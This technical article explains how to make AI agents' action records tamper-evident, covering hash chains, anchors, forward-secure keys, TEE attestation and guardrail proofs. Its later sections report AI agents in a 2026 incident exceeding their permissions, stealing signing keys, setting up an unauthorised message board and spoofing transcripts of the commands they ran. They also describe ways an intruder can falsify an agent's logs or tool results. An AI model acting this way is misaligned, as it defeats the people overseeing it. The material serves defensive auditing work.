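Certificate Transparency uses these proofs for logs that anyone can read. When a certificate authority submits a certificate, the log returns a signed timestamp as a promise to include it. If the log cannot later prove that it included the certificate, the timestamp is evidence of the broken promise. Website owners watch the logs for certificates they did not request. But a consistency proof only connects two roots held by one reader. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest operator could show different versions of a log to different readers, and their specification does not define how to compare those versions. Until readers compare roots, they have to trust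 the operator to show everyone the same log.

*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), published in June as RFC 9943, extends this idea from certificates to any signed statement. It describes a transparency service that checks the signature on each submission, applies its own admission policy, adds the statement to its log, and returns a signed inclusion proof. Anyone with the service's public key can check the proof offline. The RFC calls this proof a receipt, but it is separate from the agent's receipt, which can itself be submitted to the log. If an agent's receipt is too sensitive to send to an outside service, the company can register a signed statement of its digest instead.

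Every such service must prevent edits, deletions and forks, but the RFC does not prescribe how. A service may use trusted hardware, agreement among several machines, cryptographic proofs, or a combination, and an auditor has to judge the choice. The order of statements in the log may also differ from the order in which people signed them, so links inside the agent's own records are still useful.

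A company can also register some statements and withhold others. Birkholz and colleagues advise readers to reject a statement if they cannot find an inclusion proof from a service they trust. This could work for payments. If the payment firm refused orders that lacked such a proof, the company could not send money through that firm without logging the order.

A public blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, so that no single company can rewrite it. The accounts company could publish a root there in a transaction, without attaching any receipts. Bindschaedler and colleagues think this would help most in disputes between organisations that never agreed on a witness, such as two companies whose agents delegate work to each other. The companies still need to settle which published roots, or anchors, count, because a dishonest operator could anchor a second history under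 another name. The proposed remedy is for each operator to publish its anchoring address and identity in a signed manifest. If two anchors under that identity claim the same position, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct.

Brömme points out that a blockchain anchor shows only that a digest existed by a certain time. If several agents publish anchors separately, fees and network delays can affect the order in which the anchors appear, so an investigator should rely on numbered, linked records to establish the sequence of actions. Brömme also notes that timestamps and transparency logs can support similar evidence under different trust assumptions.

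### The Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues built a recorder that combines these layers and measured what each contributed. For every action, it stores the tool call the model proposed, any policy check or human approval, the command that ran, and its effects. It also records the sources the agent had read, digests of the code, and which agent had delegated the task. It omits the model's reasoning, partly because providers may forbid customers to log it.

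The full details of an action, the payload, stay in a separate store. The chain and trees contain only a short record with the payload's digest and some plain metadata, such as the tool's name and the time. After every 100 records, which make up an epoch, the recorder computes a Merkle root Mₜ and links it to the previous epoch:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ || Rₜ₋₁)

It then publishes Rₜ on a blockchain. If somebody deletes an entire epoch, the next one will no longer fit.

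The main test used artificial workloads of 10,000 actions. Each configuration in the table includes everything above it, except that structured CBOR replaces plain JSON.

| Configuration | Median time per record | Bytes per record | Edits and deletions detected | Reordering detected | Forks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain JSON log | 20.3 µs | 272 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Structured fields in CBOR | 6.0 µs | 476 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
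| Hash chain | 48.2 µs | 477 | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Merkle trees | 48.8 µs | 512 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Blockchain anchors | 47.6 µs | 512 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The full system takes about 48 microseconds per event, about 27 more than plain logging. The paper describes the 48 microseconds as added time, but it is the total. The added time is negligible compared with a call to a payment server. One record in a hundred takes about 30 milliseconds because the recorder also has to finish an epoch and sign a blockchain transaction. A production system could submit that transaction in the background. On 38 actions from real runs of a coding agent, plain logging took 2.4 microseconds per action, and the full system added about 14.

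The cost of anchoring depends on the network and the size of an epoch. Bindschaedler and colleagues ran 100 transactions on a test network to measure how much computation each anchor used, then applied assumed fees. For 100,000 events in epochs of 100, they projected $6,885 on Ethereum itself and $2.30 on a second-layer network, which processes transactions and settles them on Ethereum in batches. Both figures assume that one ether, Ethereum's currency, costs $2,500.

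Smaller epochs leave less time for undetected changes. At one event a second, an epoch of 10 events closes after ten seconds, but the second-layer cost rises to $22.95. An epoch of 1,000 lowers the cost to 23 cents but leaves records without an anchor for up to 17 minutes. An accounts agent may record only 100 actions a day, which would keep an epoch of 100 open all day, so the company should also anchor at fixed times. Brömme suggests anchoring high-impact events immediately and grouping routine ones, which would suit an agent that makes a few large payments among many small ones.

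The structured fields also make records easier to search. In one planted incident, a text search of the plain log for policy checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a query on the structured field returned only the relevant one. This benefit comes from how the recorder organises the data, not from hashing. The test used failures and questions the researchers wrote themselves, so it does not establish how much time an investigator would save in a real incident.

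### What the tampering test left unchanged

The tampering test applied each attack at ten positions, eight spread through the log and two at its end. With the chain alone, the verifier detected edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions. It missed those to the final record because no later record contained that record's digest.

An edit to record 5,000 breaks the chain only if record 5,001 still contains the old digest, so in the nine successes the simulated attacker must have left the later records unchanged. A real intruder with access to the file could rebuild all of them, like the clerk with the four records, and the chain's detection rate would fall from 90% to zero.

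The 100% rate for Merkle trees has the same weakness. The verifier compares a record with the leaf digest the recorder saved when it finished the epoch. If that digest is on the same disk, the intruder can replace it and recompute the tree. The anchored root is the only value in the design the intruder cannot rewrite. Against this stronger attacker, the last row of the table should still hold for anchored epochs, but the two rows above it should not.

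The newest records would also be less secure in daily use than in the test. The test's 10,000 records filled exactly 100 epochs, so even the last one belonged to a finished tree. A running log can have up to 99 unanchored records in an unfinished epoch. The company could also delay its anchors on purpose, and only someone watching for them would notice.

To test forks, the team wrote a second branch with a separate recorder and compared its roots with the anchors of the first. All ten forks produced mismatches, as expected, because different records give different roots. This shows that the software works, but the verifier must already know which anchors are genuine. Bindschaedler and colleagues did not test a timestamping service, witness or transparency log. When they say that only the blockchain configuration allowed neutral verification, they are therefore comparing it with four configurations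 that had no outside anchor.

An anchor cannot restore lost records either. If the payload store is lost and no copy exists, the root proves that a log existed but not what it contained. In Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, Kuan notes that Hugging Face, in its own account of July's attack, reported roughly 17,600 actions over five days and said that only some of the agent's logs could be recovered. A company that expects to need its receipts should copy them to another machine as it writes them.

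### Actions that never reach the recorder

All these methods protect records after the recorder has written them. A payment that bypasses the recorder, like the 9,000 euros in the earlier example, leaves no receipt, and the next root correctly matches a log that omits it. An agent that can run shell commands might make such a payment by finding the company's banking password in a configuration file and logging in to the bank directly. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. Their links between epochs reveal a missing epoch, but not an event that the recorder left out of an epoch before closing it.

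Numbering the records exposes omissions only if someone other than the recorder assigns the numbers. A recorder that assigns its own can number three receipts 57, 58 and 59 and leave out a fourth action. If the payment firm numbers the orders it receives and includes the number in each signed reply, an auditor who finds 57 and 59 but not 58 knows that an order is missing. The auditor also needs the firm's latest total to check whether orders are missing from the end. Brömme makes the general point that a monitor can check for expected events only if an independent source defines what to expect.

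The company can also make the recorder harder to bypass by giving the banking credentials only to the gateway. To make a payment, an agent must then send its request through the gateway, which writes a receipt. This leaves fewer unrecorded routes, but somebody still has to check that no other copy of the credentials exists and that the gateway records every call. Hardware attestation can give evidence about the gateway's software, but not about routes around it.

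### Erasing a record without breaking the chain

Receipts can contain personal data, such as the name and bank account of a self-employed supplier. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, people can sometimes require a company to delete such data. Removing a record would break the chain, and changing it would create a mismatch with the anchor. Recorders can avoid this conflict by encrypting the data and storing it outside the chain. The company can then destroy the encryption key, which makes the data unreadable but leaves every digest and link valid.

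In the Agent Flight Recorder, one master secret produces a key for each epoch, which in turn produces a key for each event:

Kₜ = HKDF(master, epochₜ)

kₜ,ᵢ = HKDF(Kₜ, eventᵢ)

HKDF is a standard function that derives keys from a secret and always gives the same output for the same inputs. The arrangement works well for audits because the company can give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand without letting the auditor read the rest. But if a court orders the company to hand over Kₜ, whoever receives it can read the whole epoch.

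The arrangement is less convenient for erasure. Deleting kₜ,ᵢ accomplishes nothing while the company has Kₜ, because it can derive the event's key again. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore require the operator to destroy or replace the epoch's key material. But deleting Kₜ alone is not enough either, because anyone with the master secret can derive it again using the formula above. Destroying the master secret would make every payload unreadable. A company that expects individual erasure requests would do better to encrypt each payload with its own random key, which it can delete separately, along with any backups of that key.

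Even then, the chain still contains the tool's name, the time and the payload's digest. As with receipts, someone could guess a short payload from its digest unless the company adds a random salt. If the salt is inside the encrypted payload, it becomes unreadable with everything else. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, the remaining metadata and the company's retention policy. The company also loses evidence when it erases a payload, because it can no longer show what the digest stood for.

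### What EU law requires of logs

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These must include events relevant to identifying risks and substantial changes, monitoring the system after it goes on the market, and overseeing its operation. Other articles require providers and the organisations using these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months in most cases. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that Article 12 does not require blockchains or cryptographic protection against tampering. An ordinary log file could therefore satisfy it if it recorded the required events.

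Sharif's draft gives August 2026 as the date for this duty, but the EU has since postponed it through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. An agent that only pays suppliers' invoices probably falls into neither group, so its operator would keep receipts for commercial reasons or because of other laws.

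Some of those laws set short deadlines for reporting security incidents. As Brömme explains, the NIS2 directive requires organisations in important sectors to send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and usually a final report within a month. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of products with digital elements to report severe incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities under similar 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines. An organisation that anchors its records while it responds can later support its account of when it discovered the incident and what it knew at each deadline.

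## What a compromised host can forge

An anchor protects a record once a witness has its digest, but it can't help if the record was false when the recorder wrote it. An intruder who controls the host can decide what the recorder writes and what the host reports about its own software.

### A host that checks its own software

Suppose an intruder takes over the operating system on the accounts agent's host and alters the harness so that some payments go to account 9902. An auditor logs in and runs a hashing program on the harness, expecting h3, the digest of the approved release. The hashing program reads the file through the operating system, which now runs the altered harness but returns a clean copy, kept by the intruder, to any program that reads the file. The hashing program correctly computes the digest of the clean copy and prints h3.

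The same problem affects every check that depends on the host alone:

1. The verifier learns about the host only from what the host sends.
2. A clean host computes its answers from the approved software and any keys it can read.
3. An intruder who controls the host has the same software and keys, so the altered host can compute the same answers.
4. The answers therefore cannot tell the verifier which host sent them.

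A compromised host can forge the answer even if the auditor sends a new challenge each time. If the auditor sends a random number q and asks for H(q || harness), the host can't replay an old answer, but it can hash q with the clean copy of the harness instead of the modified one. Some researchers have tried to detect the extra work by timing the reply, but the verifier then has to know exactly how fast the machine is, and the intruder can pass the challenge to a faster one. RFC 9334 separates the environment that takes measurements from the one it examines, but this doesn't help if the intruder controls both.

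A defence has to make step 1 or step 3 false. The auditor can remove the disk and hash its files on another machine, without relying on the suspect operating system. This covers the files on the disk but not the programs that were in memory. Hardware attestation is meant to provide another defence by making the answer depend on a key that the operating system can't read.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described an older version of the problem in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". A compiler turns source code into a program a machine can run, and Thompson's example was a compiler with two hidden alterations. One added a secret password to the Unix login program whenever the compiler compiled it, and the other added both alterations to any new version of the compiler. Thompson could then remove them from the compiler's source code, and the compiled version would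 keep passing them on, so anyone who read the source of either program would find nothing wrong.

Thompson's programmer and the auditor both rely on a tool that is part of the suspect system. If the harness developer's compiler were altered in this way, h3 would be the digest of a harness with a back door, and even an uncompromised host would return it. The usual remedy for Thompson's attack is to compile the compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler and compare the results, which also requires a tool from outside the suspect system.

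### Keys that cannot sign the past

Cryptography can better protect records that the host wrote before it was compromised. Bindschaedler and colleagues divide an agent's log at the moment of compromise, which they call t_c. Their recorder can protect entries written before t_c, but they do not claim that it can guarantee the truth of later ones. They take this boundary from Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey's *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999).

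With an ordinary signing key, an intruder can forge receipts dated before the compromise as well as after it. The key that signed yesterday's receipts is still on the host today, so an intruder who arrives today can sign new versions of them. Sahu warns that anyone who steals the key, or runs code with the signer's privileges, can re-sign an edited history from any point, and that nothing in the receipt format detects it.

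Schneier and Kelsey's answer is to change the key after every record and erase the old one. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee, in *Forward Integrity for Secure Audit Logs* (1997), gave the resulting property its name: an intruder who breaks in at one time cannot forge records from earlier times. In a simplified version, the recorder and a trusted machine elsewhere share a first secret key, k₁. For each record i, the recorder:

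1. computes the record's digest dᵢ, which depends on all the earlier records through the hash chain;
2. computes a tag, tᵢ = HMAC(kᵢ, dᵢ), and stores it with the record;
3. computes the next key, kᵢ₊₁ = H("next key" || kᵢ);
4. erases kᵢ.

Suppose an intruder breaks in just after record 1,037, when the only key on the host is k₁₀₃₈. To change record 1,020, the intruder needs a new tag made with k₁₀₂₀. Getting that key from k₁₀₃₈ would mean running the hash function backwards 18 times, and nobody knows a practical way to reverse even one step. The trusted machine still has k₁, so it can compute every later key and check every tag. Computing the keys for a million records takes about a tenth of a second at ten million digests a second.

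Deleting records is easier than forging them, but it can still be detected. Suppose records 1,030 to 1,037 show how the break-in happened. The intruder can delete them but can't write harmless replacements without k₁₀₃₀ and the keys after it. If the recorder continues from record 1,038, the log has a gap of eight records. If the log stops at record 1,029, it looks as though the recorder crashed, and somebody may ask why the agent kept making payments afterwards.

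The scheme also depends on erasing every copy of the old keys. A backup or a saved image of the virtual machine may still contain k₅₀₀. An intruder who finds it can compute all the later keys and forge every record from 500 onwards.

Changing the key less often is simpler but protects less. The system journal in many Linux distributions has an optional feature of this kind, which changes its key every 15 minutes by default. At one record a second, an intruder who arrives just before a key change can forge up to 900 earlier records. A log anchored every 100 records would gain little from keys that change this slowly.

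Anyone who can check an HMAC tag can also make one, as in the earlier example of the company and its bank. Signatures avoid this problem. Each morning the recorder could generate 86,400 key pairs, one for each second of the day, and send the public keys to a separate machine, which would sign the list. The recorder would erase each private key after using it. An auditor who trusts the separate machine's public key could check the day's receipts without being able to sign any. The private keys would take up about 2.8 megabytes.

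None of this stops a dishonest operator, who controlled the host before the first record and could have kept every key. Forward integrity protects only records written before a host is compromised, so it protects none of the records in such an operator's log.

### A break-in 37 seconds after an anchor

Suppose the recorder writes one record a second and sends an anchor to an outside witness after every 100 records. At 10:00:00 it anchors records 1 to 1,000. The intruder takes control at 10:00:37, after the recorder has written another 37 records. The next anchor is due at 10:01:40.

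The second column of the table assumes a hash chain, the anchors and an ordinary signing key on the host. Each of the other columns adds one protection, either a new key for every record or a copy of each record sent to another machine as soon as the recorder writes it.

| Records | No further protection | Forward-secure keys | Off-host copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | The intruder can delete them but not change them undetected | Same | The copies survive |
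| 1,001–1,037 | The intruder can change, remove or replace them undetected | The intruder can delete them but not change them undetected | The copies survive |
| 1,038 onwards | They can be false from the start | Same | Same |

With no further protection, the intruder has 63 seconds to rewrite and re-sign 37 records, which takes milliseconds. At 10:01:40 the recorder sends the witness a digest of the rewritten log. From then on, an auditor who compares the log with the witness's digest finds a match, so the anchor makes the forged log look authentic.

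Anchoring more often reduces the number of records at risk, but only while the anchors are being recorded. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that if the blockchain they use is unavailable, the agent keeps running and its new records remain unanchored. In this example, an hour's outage would expose 3,600 records instead of 37.

Off-host copies protect content that an anchor cannot restore, provided that the host can add copies but not delete or replace them. If the recorder's login can delete old copies, the intruder can use that login to delete them too. A nightly backup would contain none of the 37 records. The other machine might be untrustworthy, so it makes sense to use forward-secure tags as well, which let an auditor check whether that machine has changed a copy.

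Neither protection establishes that record 1,038 or any later record is true. The harness can send 4,800 euros to account 9902 while the recorder writes a receipt for account 4417. The recorder signs the false receipt with the current key, copies it to the other machine and includes it in the next anchor. Every check passes, although the bank statement would show that the money went to account 9902.

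The company also has to find out when the break-in happened, and it can't rely on the compromised log for that. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes an earlier case in which AI agents under test gained administrator access to an internal server on 26 June 2026, and staff found evidence of it on 5 July. A log that adds one record a second would gain about 777,600 records in those nine days, and any of them could be false. If nobody can date the break-in, an auditor has to suspect even more of the log.

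### Where to keep the key and the recorder

An intruder who copies the recorder's key can sign records on any machine for as long as verifiers accept the key. Even without copying the key, an intruder can get false records signed while they still have access to the signer.

OpenAI's report describes the theft of a signing key. On 13 July, agents obtained the key that signed administrator tokens for an internal server and used it to make a token that the server accepted. Six days later, agents in a separate test, running on a different model, found key material that the earlier agents had left in a cache and used it to make another valid token.

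If the company discovers that somebody has stolen the recorder's key, it has to tell verifiers to stop accepting new signatures made with it. Old receipts also become doubtful, because the thief could have forged and backdated any of them. Receipts that a witness anchored before the theft are still good evidence.

| Key and recorder | What an intruder on the agent's host can do | What the intruder cannot do without a further break-in |
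|---|---|---|
| File and program on the host | Copy the key and sign anything, anywhere | Make a changed log match earlier anchors |
| Hardware security module used by the host | Get false records signed while access lasts | Take the key away |
| Gateway on a separate machine | Send it real calls and false explanations | Change or sign its records |
| Receiving service | Send it real orders | Change or sign its records |

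A hardware security module stores a private key and signs the data it receives without releasing the key. It protects the key from theft better than from misuse, because it cannot distinguish a false receipt from a true one, or an intruder's request from the recorder's. The intruder could even have it sign receipts dated next month and save them for later.

The module can limit this damage if it adds its own running number to everything it signs. An intruder who arrives after signature 1,037 can't get a new signature numbered 1,020, so backdated receipts would be out of order. Receipts prepared for next month would carry this month's numbers. An auditor can compare the module's latest number with the log to find out how many signatures are missing, though the receipts themselves could still be false.

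Sahu's format allows a receipt to carry a second signature made with a different algorithm. This helps if somebody breaks one of the algorithms, but not if an intruder finds both private keys on the same host.

A gateway on another machine makes the outside call itself, so its log is better evidence than the host's of which call took place. If the host's log contains a payment to account 4417 and the gateway's log has one to 9902, the mismatch is a sign of compromise. But the intruder can still send calls through the gateway with false reasons attached, such as a fraudulent payment labeled with the digest of a genuine invoice and the name of an innocent clerk. The gateway should therefore mark which parts of a receipt it observed and which it copied from the host.

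Putting the gateway on a different machine is also not enough if the same administrator account controls both. OpenAI reports that on 19 July agents gained control of a machine beneath one internal service and moved through the systems connected to it. It concludes that controls need to be independent of one another. For the accounts department, this means nobody should be able to use a login found on the agent's host to change the gateway or its log.

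The payment firm's records would stay intact even if an attacker took over every machine the company owns. They are also the only records in the table that an outsider could use as evidence against a dishonest company, since the company could make its own gateway produce false records. Like any signed request, they don't show whether the agent, an employee or an intruder caused the order.

### Truthful receipts from a deceived agent

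An intruder can deceive the agent without touching the model, the recorder or the key. Suppose an invoice lists a new account, 9902, for payment. The agent uses a tool to check in the supplier register whether the account belongs to the supplier. The lookup returns no, but the intruder changes the result to yes before it reaches the model. The model then requests the payment, which is reasonable given the result it received.

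The harness's receipts accurately show that the agent checked the account, received a yes and paid. The agent followed the company's rules, and an investigator who rebuilt the model's whole prompt would find a good reason for the payment. Moving the signing key to safer hardware would only make the receipts more reliable evidence of the information the agent acted on.

What the investigator can discover depends on where the intruder falsified the answer. If the intruder changed it on the agent's host, after it passed through the gateway, the gateway's record contains a "no" followed by a payment. Alone, that record suggests the agent ignored a refusal. Comparing it with the harness's record of the prompt shows that the answer changed between the gateway and the prompt. If the intruder had instead altered the register's database, the gateway and the harness would both have recorded a "yes",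 and only the register's own history could reveal the change.

The register could sign its replies, but the model cannot check a signature, and a harness on a compromised host can skip the check. It would be better for the gateway to require the register's signed reply before forwarding a payment. The signature must cover the question as well as the answer, or the intruder could attach an old confirmation of account 4417 to an order for account 9902. The reply also needs a date or a one-time value, so that the intruder can't keep reusing a confirmation issued before the supplier closed its account.

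### The records of the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July 2026. Investigators had to work with ordinary logs from several organisations, and some of those logs came from machines the agents had controlled.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes an action log of more than 17,000 events. The company used AI analysis agents to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys, which it says took hours instead of days. It ran an open-weight model on its own machines because commercial models had refused to process the attack commands. The company could reconstruct what the attacker had done, but it still did not know which model was behind the attack.

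*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later account, which is the source of the 17,600-action figure. Hugging Face reconstructed the actions from the agent's own logs on a code sandbox the agent had used, and grouped them into roughly 6,280 clusters. The July disclosure had called the action log "full", but the later account refers to the actions the company was "able to recover", which is the safer description. The attacker could also have tampered with a log on a machine it used, so investigators need other records to confirm it.

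OpenAI had such records. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files preserved from a third-party storage account, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. In its investigation, Hugging Face had also found the storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers. This is good evidence even without signatures, because the two companies collected their records separately and the details matched.

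Most of the evidence about the agents' side came from OpenAI. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board the agents had set up without permission.

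To estimate how much was missing, the researchers took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Many transcripts had small gaps, partly because resets had erased recent activity, so the researchers put their coverage of the agents' activity on the board at a bit over 90%. The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them and tested their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

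METR could not be certain that the messages were unchanged. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board, agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that ran it. METR saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never saw one succeed, and it considers a significant change unlikely. If OpenAI had sent a digest of the board to an outside witness every day, METR could have checked whether messages covered by digests from before the agents gained those rights had changed.

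Some transcripts were already false when the system wrote them, a problem that anchors would not have solved. At least 96 appeared to show an agent running one command when a different one had run. In one, the recorded command should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". METR found only small, obvious tests, but its automated search had missed some known cases, and METR could not rule out subtler ones.

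OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. But METR found altered outputs in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. Both findings could be correct if the graders and monitors used other logs, though METR guessed that a model grading the agents' methods would have read transcripts like these. METR's specific examples are better evidence of whether the agents falsified any transcripts than OpenAI's general statement is.

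The outside researchers also depended on OpenAI for access. They spent six days at its offices, where they could request data but not retrieve it themselves. OpenAI first gave them only about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When it later supplied a broader set, the researchers substantially revised their report. OpenAI said the transcripts were unredacted. The researchers noticed nothing to contradict this, but they had no independent record to check the transcripts against. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR says it cannot rule out that the model misled them.

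## Hardware-signed evidence of what is running

In the earlier example of a compromised host, the operating system gave the hashing program a clean copy of the harness while an altered version ran. Hardware attestation is meant to prevent this. The machine hashes each piece of software before running it, so an altered program cannot conceal its changes before it is hashed. The machine then signs the digests with a key that the operating system cannot read.

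### Measured boot

Many computers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that holds signing keys and a set of registers. Software cannot write a value of its choice into the registers used at boot. It can only give the TPM a digest, which the TPM combines with whatever the register already holds:

new value = H(old value || new digest)

When somebody switches on the accounts agent's host, the register starts at v₀, a row of zeros. Each stage then hashes the next one before starting it:

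1. The firmware hashes the bootloader: v₁ = H(v₀ || H(bootloader)).
2. The bootloader hashes the operating system's kernel: v₂ = H(v₁ || H(kernel)).
3. The kernel hashes the harness: v₃ = H(v₂ || h3).

The machine also keeps a log of these digests. To check the machine, the auditor sends a random number, and the TPM signs that number together with v₃. The auditor recalculates v₃ from the log, checks that it matches the signed value, then compares each digest in the log with a reference value from the software's publisher. The auditor needs the log as well as the register because a real machine starts many programs, often in a different order each time, and the register's final value depends on the order.

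Suppose an intruder has altered the bootloader. The firmware hashed it before it ran, so the register already contains the wrong digest. The altered bootloader can start an altered kernel and give the TPM the approved kernel's digest, but to hide itself, it would have to find a digest that brings the register to v₂, which means reversing the hash function. Restarting the machine resets the register, but then the firmware hashes the altered bootloader again.

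A stage that records false measurements can still hide everything that comes after it. Keylime's *Attestation Security*, the documentation of an open-source attestation tool, warns that the TPM does not ensure that log entries are accurate, so the verifier has to trust the firmware and bootloader to record them accurately. Nothing measures the first stage. IETF's *RFC 9334* (2023) calls such a component a root of trust. In Keylime's example, the TPM shares this role with a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the server's motherboard.

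Measured boot also doesn't block anything. A machine with an altered kernel starts normally, and nobody finds out until a verifier asks for the signed register. (Secure boot is a separate feature that refuses to start unsigned software.)

The registers also don't show what happens to a program after it has loaded. If an intruder exploits a flaw in the kernel at 10:00:37 and changes the harness in memory, v₃ is the same at 10:05 as it was at 10:00. *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, from the US research organisation MITRE, calls attestation at launch foundational but attestation at runtime "largely undefined". MITRE's draft specification of July 2026, *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework*, separates evidence into three layers: the hardware and its firmware, the software image as loaded, and the behaviour of the kernel and programs while they run. Most systems built for agents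 so far cover only the first two.

### The report from a trusted execution environment

A TPM does not isolate programs from the system they run on, so a cloud provider's administrator could read the recorder's key from the memory of a correctly booted machine without changing any register. A TEE adds this isolation. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine from its host, and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves separate a small virtual machine from a larger one.

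As the platform loads software into the TEE, it computes a launch measurement. The bank can then check the accounts agent as follows:

1. The bank sends a random number, q.
2. The software in the TEE creates a key pair and asks the platform for a report containing H(q || public key).
3. The platform puts that digest, the launch measurement and its own firmware version in a report and signs it.
4. The bank follows the chain of certificates from the signing key up to the root certificate of the chip maker or cloud provider, which it already holds as a trusted key.
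5. The bank compares the measurement with its reference values. It rejects old firmware with known flaws and any TEE in debug mode, which would let the host read its memory.
6. The bank recomputes H(q || public key) and compares the result with the report.

If every check passes, the bank can conclude that the approved software started in a genuine TEE, that the platform made the report after the bank chose q, and that this software holds the matching private key. The bank can then encrypt messages that only the TEE can read. An intruder on the host can still hash a clean copy of the harness, but no longer has the key needed to sign the answer.

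The bank also has to know which measurement to expect. With a reproducible build, it can compute the value from the source code instead of accepting the company's word. Every update changes the measurement, so somebody has to maintain a list of approved values and remove old releases when researchers find flaws in them. Otherwise the company, or an intruder, could start a vulnerable old version and still pass the bank's check.

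The launch measurement covers only what the platform loaded at the start. In a Nitro enclave this is the complete image, but in an AMD virtual machine it may be only the firmware. The firmware then has to measure the kernel and programs with a virtual TPM inside the protected machine, so a matching launch measurement might not cover the harness.

| What an intruder on the host tries | What happens |
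|---|---|
| Starts an altered harness | The measurement changes, if it covers the harness |
| Reads the recorder's key from memory | The hardware prevents it |
| Sends last month's report | The report does not contain q |
| Stops the agent or drops its messages | The attack succeeds |
| Supplies a false invoice or an old copy of saved data | The attack succeeds unless the harness checks for it |
| Exploits a flaw in the harness | The attack succeeds, and the measurement stays the same |

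These results assume that nobody has extracted the platform's signing key or relayed a report from another machine.

The last three attacks work because the TEE still depends on the host for processor time, storage and network connections. If the host stops responding, the bank cannot tell an attack from a power cut. The host could also return yesterday's encrypted copy of the supplier register, which lists a since-closed account as open. Encryption would not reveal this, because the old copy decrypts correctly.

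The harness can prevent some false inputs. When it looks up a supplier over an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE, the host can't change the answer from no to yes, as the intruder did in the earlier example. But the harness can't detect a fraudulent invoice sent from the supplier's own email account.

### Proof that a guardrail ran

Suppose the company hires a contractor to run its accounts agent. The contractor promises to check every reply with a guardrail, a program that examines an agent's inputs, replies or tool calls. The contractor won't reveal its prompts, so the company cannot inspect the agent.

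Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, propose a way to prove this promise. The guardrail is open source, and a public wrapper program passes all the agent's inputs and outputs through it. The contractor loads the wrapper into a Nitro enclave, which measures it, and only then adds the private agent. For a question x and a response r, the wrapper requests a report that contains:

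- m, the launch measurement of the wrapper and guardrail (not the manifest digest that had this letter earlier);
- d = Hash(x, r).

The company checks the signature chain up to Amazon's root certificate, compares m with the value it computed from the public code, and hashes its own copies of x and r to get d. The agent stays private because m does not cover it.

Jin and colleagues tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, using GPT-5.1 as its model. They simulated three kinds of tampering:

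| Change | Detected |
|---|---|
| One line of the guardrail's code | 10 of 10 |
| One random byte of the signed report | 100 of 100 |
| The response shown to the user | 100 of 100 |

As in the earlier tests of setup checks, each change altered exactly what one of the checks compares, so the results give little evidence of whether the checks would catch a skilled attacker.

The time measurements are more informative. They used one guardrail for harmful content, Llama Guard 3, and one for false statements, Loki.

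| Task | Ordinary machine | Enclave | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 421 ms | 547 ms | 30% |
| Response in the same test | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 28% |
| Response in the same test | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 25% |

Creating each report added about 100 milliseconds, and verifying it added about 5. Jin and colleagues attribute the slowdown to encryption and network proxies in the enclave. They give an average slowdown of 34%, which matches the first two rows, but the average across all four is 30%. Response times also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1,663 milliseconds in the second row, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

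The enclave cost $0.192 per hour instead of $0.0104, or 18.5 times as much. Most of the difference comes from renting a larger machine, because a Nitro enclave keeps its whole system in memory. Over a 730-hour month, the bill would rise from about $8 to $140, which is affordable for an agent that pays invoices but could be too much for a hobbyist's chatbot.

The proof depends on Amazon, whose hypervisor isolates the enclave and measures its code. It also doesn't cover the models, because GPT-5.1 and Llama Guard both ran on their providers' servers. The guardrail reached Llama Guard through a service called OpenRouter. The measured code determines which service receives a request and can check that service's certificate, but m contains no digest of either model's weights. The company can therefore conclude that the wrapper requested a Llama Guard check, but not that the genuine Llama Guard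 weights performed it.

The private agent could also attack the wrapper from inside. OpenClaw can run commands, and a command that changed the guardrail after launch would not change m. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the private part to text, such as prompts, that the enclave never executes.

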